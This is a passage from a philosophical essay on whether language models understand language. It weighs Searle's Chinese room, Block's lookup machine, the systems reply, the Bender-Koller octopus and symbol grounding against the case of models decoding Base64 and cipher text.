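A network called Othello-GPT goes a step further, because researchers showed that it uses its map. It learned the board game Othello only from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" and never saw a board. Inside it, researchers found a representation of which squares were empty and which held each player's discs. When they changed a disc in that representation, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. It had learned from statistics about moves, and what it learned was also about the board. (Othello has 64 squares and fixed rules, so the result may not extend to cities and spiders.)

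Kim still warns against moving from tracking to grasping, since a thermostat tracks temperature without understanding heat. The strength of the third premise depends on what "understand" means. If it means having a certain internal organisation, the premise is nearly true by definition. If it means using content reliably and flexibly, one correct answer is not enough, and the model would have to use the same content in many tasks. If it means grasping what words refer to, the premise assumes what it should prove, and the dispute becomes the one the philosopher John Searle began with the Chinese room, about whether handling symbols could ever be enough for understanding.

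### A machine that looks up every answer

Block's 1981 paper is best known for describing a machine that talks sensibly but has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". Programmers list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one and types the next line. It does the same with each later sentence. Its replies are as good as its programmers could make them, although it only searches a list.

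Block assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. The list would then have to hold 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block accepts this because the machine only has to be logically possible to show that sensible replies don't guarantee intelligence.

Codes make the list longer still. If the conversation stays in one code, the programmers need another complete list for each code, so plain English and the 25 shift ciphers take 26 lists. If the person may change codes with every sentence, each of their 50 sentences has 26 possible forms, multiplying the number of conversations by 26⁵⁰, or nearly 10⁷¹. A machine that had learned the rule for shift ciphers would need only a little extra machinery. It can therefore seem that a system that handles many codes without growing enormously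 with each one must have some understanding.

But someone could put an ordinary decoding program in front of Block's machine. The machine would then need only one list for every code, and it would be no more intelligent than before. Block also considers the more general proposal that intelligence is the ability to converse sensibly without explosive growth in the work required. He replies that accepting this means giving up the idea that behaviour alone is enough for intelligence, because the proposal sets a condition on what happens inside the machine. He adds that a machine might meet the condition without being intelligent, and gives the example of a computer that imitates a person by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body.

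No real language model could hold general conversations the way Block's machine does, because its billions of weights couldn't store even a tiny part of the list. But a model could pass a narrow test that way. There are about 200 countries, so a table that gives the capital of each in plain English and all 25 shift ciphers needs only about 5,200 entries. This is another weakness of the Paris question. A test of understanding should draw its questions from a range too large for any table the model could store.

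### Two telegraphists

An experienced telegraphist hears Morse code as words and can reply before writing anything down. A beginner writes down one letter at a time and then reads the result. If both know English, both will understand an English message, but the expert will understand it sooner. A beginner who knew no English could write down the same letters perfectly without understanding the message. Answering without writing out the decoding is striking in a model, as it is in a telegraphist, because it shows fluency in the code.

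A model that decodes implicitly might resemble the expert, or it might resemble a beginner who keeps the notepad out of sight. Their errors would differ. In Morse, "h" is four dots and "s" is three, so a missed dot turns "hand" into "sand":

| Situation | Reading letter by letter | Hearing words |
|---|---|---|
| A dot is lost from "shake my hand" | Writes "shake my sand" | Hears "hand" and may not notice the fault |
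| The sender really means "shake my sand" | Writes "sand" | May hear "hand" |
| The message is random letters | Does as well as with ordinary text | Does much worse than with ordinary text |
| Typical mistake | A letter with a similar signal | A more likely word |

Models show both patterns. GPT-4's "own" for "owl" is the kind of mistake an expert makes. So are the synonyms that models sometimes wrote in CipherBank, although in that test they had written out their reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success with long random strings is more like a beginner's careful copying. But a preference for likely words shows only that a system has learned which words go together. A phone's autocorrect makes the same kind of mistake, and people don't think it understands the message.

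Testing whether one misreading carries through to different tasks would be more revealing. Suppose a coded sentence reads "He left his boat by the door," and the model misreads "boat" as "coat". If a single internal reading guides all its answers, they should all fit a coat, with wool as the probable material, "manteau" as the French translation and keeping the owner warm as the purpose. If separate fragments of memory produce each answer, the model might give wool as the material but translate the word as the French for "boat". This resembles the test of whether a model agrees with itself, but it checks whether the model's mistakes are consistent.

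An experimenter could count how often a model misreads the same encoded sentence in two different tasks. Each task would need its own conversation, so that one answer couldn't influence the other. If the model misread 100 of 1,000 sentences in each task, and the misreadings were independent, about ten sentences would be misread in both. If both answers relied on one shared reading, nearly all 100 would be. Some sentences are harder to read than others, which would raise the overlap even without a shared reading, so the experimenter should count only pairs of answers that fit the same wrong word. The model would also have to receive the encoded text itself, because a faulty program that decoded the text first would make the mistakes agree too.

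## Whether handling symbols could ever be understanding

Even if the misreading test showed that a single internal reading guides all of a model's answers, someone persuaded by the Chinese room could still deny that the model understands anything. Searle's argument applies to any system that works by running a program, however well it performs.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, but he follows English rules for which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others. The rules identify the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside know that the batches contain a story and questions about it, and they can't distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also receives stories and questions in English, and his answers in the two languages look equally good from outside, but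 he understands only the English.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives the three premises and conclusion that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal, which means that they respond to the form of symbols and not to their meaning.
2. Human minds have contents, so that a thought can be about a hamburger or a city.
3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough, by itself, to produce contents.
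4. Therefore, running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

The room supports the third premise. The man does everything the program requires, so if that were enough for understanding Chinese, he would understand it.

Some critics object that Searle's argument moves from premises about programs to a conclusion about running them. A program does nothing until it is run, and a computer running it is a physical system with causes and effects. The philosopher David Chalmers parodies the argument by concluding that following a recipe is not enough to make a cake, because recipes are purely formal, form is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly. Searle holds that the same program could run on a computer, a system of water pipes or a man with a rulebook, and that the program alone doesn't supply whatever physical powers any of these has. He accepts that machines can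 think, because he regards brains as machines.

### A room that receives Base64

Now suppose the people outside send their Chinese questions in Base64. The plain text has to be Chinese, because if it were English, the man would decode it, read "What is the capital of France?" and understand it.

Computers usually store a Chinese character as three bytes, and Base64 turns three bytes into four characters. In a message written entirely in Chinese, each character therefore always has the same coded form:

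| Chinese | Meaning | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| 法国 | France | `5rOV` `5Zu9` |
| 首都 | capital | `6aaW` `6YO9` |
| ？ | question mark | `77yf` |
| 巴黎 | Paris | `5be0` `6buO` |

The man receives `5rOV5Zu96aaW6YO977yf`. A second rulebook lists the Chinese character for each group of four symbols, so he looks up the groups and copies out five characters. He finds the reply with the first rulebook, then uses the second in reverse and hands out `5be06buO`. The people outside decode this as "Paris", but the man doesn't know that anyone asked about France.

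The second book gives him more work and no more understanding. His whole procedure is

reply = encode(answer(decode(message)))

This is just a longer program, and Searle's third premise covers programs of any length. Searle made a similar addition himself when he replied to the suggestion that a computer inside a robot might understand. He put the man inside the robot and gave him more symbols and instructions.

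In this version of the room, the man decodes explicitly, since he writes out the Chinese. To imitate implicit decoding, someone could replace every Chinese character in the first rulebook with its group of four. The man would then go straight from code to code, and no Chinese would appear in the room. People outside might find this more impressive, but he would be doing less work and would understand just as little.

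He could, however, understand Base64 if the second book explained the rule in English instead of listing the groups. He could then apply the rule to any text and say why it works. Understanding a code is therefore different from understanding a message written in it.

The man in Searle's Chinese room can read English directly, whereas a language model receives even plain English as a string of numbers. If Searle is right, the model understands a plain question no better than a coded one.

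### The system and the man

The most common objection to the Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which holds that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, including him, the rulebooks, the notes and the stores of symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Block among the first to press it. Paul and Patricia Churchland make the same point about brains, in which no single neuron understands English.

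The Base64 room neither strengthens nor weakens this reply. The decoding book is a list of four-character groups, and adding it to the room doesn't change whether the system understands Chinese.

Searle answers that the man could memorise the rulebooks, do all the work in his head and even leave the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, since nothing in it lies outside the man.

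Defenders of the systems reply reject the last step. *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head to Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the process might, if it met certain other conditions. The computer scientist John McCarthy argues similarly in a draft letter, *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), that computers constantly run one program that carries out the instructions of another, and that the abilities of the two shouldn't be confused.

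Searle argues that the two processes in the man's head are not even remotely alike. The man knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, but all he knows about the Chinese symbols is that one squiggle follows another. Searle adds that if the right input, output and program were enough for understanding, we might have to say that a stomach understands, because it too processes information at some level of description.

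But the dispute is about whether the Chinese process knows what its symbols refer to. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, yet he seems to assume that it doesn't. The man's ignorance of Chinese shows that the system doesn't understand it only if we already accept that he would share any understanding his work produced.

The philosopher David Cole imagines a version of Searle's Chinese room in which the program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language show a different set of memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. Cole argues that if anyone in this room understands, there must be two of them, and neither can be the man running the program.

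Cole's test would normally give a different result for a room that answers in both Chinese and Base64. If the room's coded answers showed the same beliefs as its plain ones, that would point to one mind that can use two scripts, while contradictions would point to two minds or to no stable believer. The test gives people who accept the systems reply a reason to care whether a model's answers agree across codes, though it can't show that anyone in the room understands.

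### Could the symbols mean anything at all?

In a 1990 *Scientific American* article, Searle added another argument for his third premise. The man might get bored and decide that the Chinese symbols stand for chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Searle claimed there is no limit to such interpretations, because the symbols have no meaning of their own.

McCarthy replied that cryptography shows this is false for long texts. An English cryptogram that replaces each letter with another generally has only one solution if it is longer than about 20 letters. If Searle were right, such cryptograms would often have several.

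A short calculation shows why. The alphabet can be rearranged in 26! ways, and picking out one of them takes log₂(26!), or about 88 bits of information. A letter could carry up to 4.7 bits if all letters were equally likely, but McCarthy estimates that English carries only about one bit per letter. The remaining 3.7 bits of each letter help to rule out wrong solutions:

letters needed ≈ 88 / 3.7 ≈ 24

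Chinese has many more symbols, so it would need a longer text, but McCarthy thinks a few hundred characters would be enough. Someone who reads the character for "dog" as "IBM" must read it that way every time it appears, and the other characters in each sentence soon make that impossible. One could invent a language in which the conversation was a stock-market prediction, but a description of that language would be almost as long as the conversation.

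This is a good reply to the claim that symbols can mean anything, but it gives less support to the claim that a system understands them. A person solves an English cryptogram by knowing what English looks like, and the solution is another string of letters. The solver learns from it which text was encoded, but not what the text is about.

McCarthy therefore extends the argument from texts to machines. Suppose a scientist examines a program that converses in Chinese and works out which parts of its memory represent beliefs and goals. If these explain most of what the program does, a very different set is extremely unlikely to explain it as well. McCarthy calls it "optional" whether we say that the program really has the beliefs and goals the scientist identified, but he adds that we have no better basis for ascribing beliefs to one another. Searle would say that even if only one interpretation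 works, the scientist is interpreting the symbols, not the program.

### Is a trained network like a rulebook?

Searle wrote about programs whose rules people had written. Nobody writes the weights of a language model, and the model works with vectors instead of whole symbols. Brinz (2025), in *The Flashcard Sorter*, argues that Searle's argument still applies to language models despite these differences.

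Brinz asks the reader to imagine joining a university study and sorting cards with unfamiliar pictograms. Each day a parcel of card boxes arrives. You set one box aside, use the others and a book called MODEL to fill a new box, and compare your result with the one you set aside. You then use a second book, TRAINING, to change the rules in MODEL so that you do better the next day. Later, you fill several boxes a day, and each morning you adjust the rules by following a single card. Eventually you put TRAINING away and just sort.

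Then the police arrest you for explaining how to build bombs. The pictograms were numbers, each box of about 12,000 cards was the vector for a word, and the parcels were questions. You have pretrained, fine-tuned and used a language model by hand.

The police have evidence that you understood. Your boxes for "trigger" and "detonator" contain similar numbers, and you changed the box for "trigger" depending on whether the context was a bomb or an emotion. The rules in MODEL are in your handwriting, and some of the boxes you trained on represented pictures of bombs. You truthfully reply that you had no idea what any of it meant.

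The case includes vectors, learning and pictures, the three features that critics say the original room lacks. Brinz concludes that if the Chinese room shows that running a program isn't enough for understanding, the card sorter shows the same about a language model. He doesn't claim that either argument is sound, and he accepts that the new one has every problem the old one has. The systems reply therefore applies here too, and its supporters can agree that the sorter knows nothing about bombs but ask whether the whole system of cards, rules and sorter understands.

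Coded prompts would make no difference to the sorter. The parcels for "What is the capital of France?" and its Base64 form would contain different boxes, but both would be meaningless to the sorter, who probably wouldn't notice that one was in code.

Kim thinks the room is persuasive mainly because we picture a person turning the pages of a fixed book. The symbols in such a book have only the relations its author wrote down, so "mountain" is no closer to "river" than to anything else. The person also doesn't know whether a question is about emotions or geography. Kim argues that trained models differ in both respects, because they develop their own internal structure and have some limited access to it.

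The evidence for that access is much weaker than the evidence for structure. As evidence of access, Kim cites experiments at Anthropic in which a researcher added the vector for a concept to a model's hidden states and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, the most capable model named the concept about 20 percent of the time. A separate study of 21 open models found no sign that they could report their own word probabilities more accurately than a similar model could.

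Kim compares a trained model to a person who has only a Chinese rulebook but gives sensible answers to questions in Japanese. The book would have to contain something that the two languages share. This comparison is too generous for Base64, because a model's training text includes Base64, as if the rulebook already had some pages on Japanese. It fits Erziev's encodings better, because few people can ever have written anything in most of them. Even there, the model may have learned a general method for undoing substitutions, which concerns symbols rather than what they stand for.

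Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* goes further than Kim and declares Searle's classic argument dead. The essay illustrates a model's map of meanings with a graph of how deadly and how fast some animals are. The rattlesnake, at (8, 3), is closer to the scorpion at (5, 2) than to the tiger at (10, 10), with distances of about 3.2 and 7.3 units. A real model learns a much larger map on its own. The essay argues that such a map is a form of semantics, which Searle said computers lack. It defines understanding as using structures that work like the ones the human brain relies on to understand, and leaves conscious experience aside.

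In the flashcard case, the boxes for "trigger" and "detonator" are close together, so the map is already there, and the sorter still understands nothing. The map doesn't refute the claim that the person doing the work understands nothing, but it weakens Searle's claim that the system contains only rules for matching one shape to another. People who ask whether the whole system understands can now point to the map as a specific structure within it.

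Unlike the essay, Kim doesn't claim to have refuted Searle. Kim concludes that the Chinese room no longer makes it obvious that a trained model understands nothing. This seems right, because an argument that relies on an intuition about a rulebook needs more support when the system is quite unlike one.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, ask a narrower question than Searle's, which is whether a system can learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey:

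meaning = a set of pairs (expression, communicative intent)

For Bender and Koller, understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open, so they argue that text alone doesn't contain enough information to learn how expressions relate to intents.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

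The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a new coconut catapult and asks for B's thoughts, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often replied that way to similar messages. A accepts the answer, but only because A supplies the meaning. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything and has no useful reply.

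A code doesn't link words to the world in this way. It is a different kind of relation:

code = a set of pairs (expression, expression)

If A and B sometimes sent a message in Base64 with the plain text beside it, the octopus could learn the code. It could then decode perfectly and still not know what a coconut is. Decoding doesn't even require meaningful text, as the random strings in *Base64Bench* show.

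Bender and Koller reach a similar conclusion about systems that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translations. If such systems became as accurate as other translation systems, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, rather than that a system can learn meaning from text. By the same reasoning, reading Base64 doesn't require understanding either.

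Success with codes does weaken one of their supporting arguments. They say that to keep giving plausible replies without learning meaning, the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. Models that convert random strings haven't memorised them, so a system that learns from text can pick up rules that cover endless new cases. Learning such rules is therefore a third possibility, besides memorising replies and learning meaning. It helps to explain how a model could do well without learning meaning, so success with codes doesn't show that models have learned it.

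The bear example is weaker now than it was in 2020. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 for help against a bear, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chat models give sensible advice. But Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely on text, and they allow that a system could learn some meaning from photographs or from labels that people add. Many current models learn from images, and people judge their replies during instruction training, so a correct answer from such a model, in code or in plain English, is no longer a clean test of the octopus argument.

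### Connecting words to the world

Grounding is the connection between symbols and the things they stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem of lacking it by imagining someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone, where each definition leads only to more Chinese.

One answer is to connect the model to a camera. Nonzero points out that a model with image recognition can identify an apple through a phone and suggest desserts to make with it. Searle replies that a camera only sends the room more symbols. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the man also gets a paper tape of binary digits, not knowing that they come from a video camera. An image in Base64 would be the same kind of tape, and a man who decoded it perfectly would still have a long list of numbers rather than a picture.

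The philosopher Jerry Fodor agreed with Searle that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but thought Searle had too quickly dismissed the idea that adding a camera could help. Even if a man passing symbols along inside a robot is the wrong kind of link between its words and the world, that doesn't show that every kind of link would fail.

Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the problem Harnad raised about symbols also arises for a model's vectors, and that solving it requires referential grounding, a connection that makes an internal state refer to a particular thing. On their account, the state must carry information about the thing and must have acquired the job of doing so through selection or learning. Training on human feedback could give it that job if people reward answers for being true of the world. In limited domains, pretraining might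 be enough. They conclude that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for such grounding.

In the flashcard case, the police rely on this idea when they trace the daily feedback cards to real bomb-makers. That connection doesn't make the sorter guilty, but Mollo and Millière ask whether the numbers are about bombs, which could be true even if the sorter doesn't know it.

Others think the connection comes from the community of speakers. Kim reports that, according to the philosopher Emma Borg, a model's sentences get their meaning from the way people already use the words. This account extends naturally to coded words. `UGFyaXM=` refers to Paris because English speakers use "Paris" for the city and programmers agreed on a 64-character table for encoding data. Borg still doubts that it makes sense to say the models understand.

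On any of these accounts, a coded word gets its reference from the plain word it encodes. If a model's internal state for "Paris" is about the city, and the model reaches the same state when it reads the word in Base64, then the coded question is about the city for the model too. But if that state isn't about anything, decoding the word can't make it about the city.

### What the encoded case can change

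Encoded questions give a reader who accepts Searle's argument no reason to change their mind. A successful concept swap in Base64 would show one formal process feeding another, which Searle never denied was possible. Failures with rare codes shouldn't strengthen this reader's view either, because the man in the room would also fail if pages were missing from his second book, and he understood no Chinese even when the book was complete.

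A reader who rejects the Chinese room argument because of the systems reply still has to decide which systems understand. The evidence about codes helps with this, particularly on whether a model's beliefs stay the same when the script changes and whether plain and coded questions lead to the same internal states. If the reader instead accepts the octopus argument, decoding is just a skill with text, and it is more relevant how a model learned about France and whether anything besides text was involved.

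Many readers will partly doubt all of these arguments. They might think that internal structure matters but be unsure whether it is enough for understanding. The Base64 swap experiment would help with part of the question by showing whether the model treats the coded spider as the same thing as the plain one. To decide whether either is about spiders, readers would need a theory of reference, which they could test just as well on a question in plain English.
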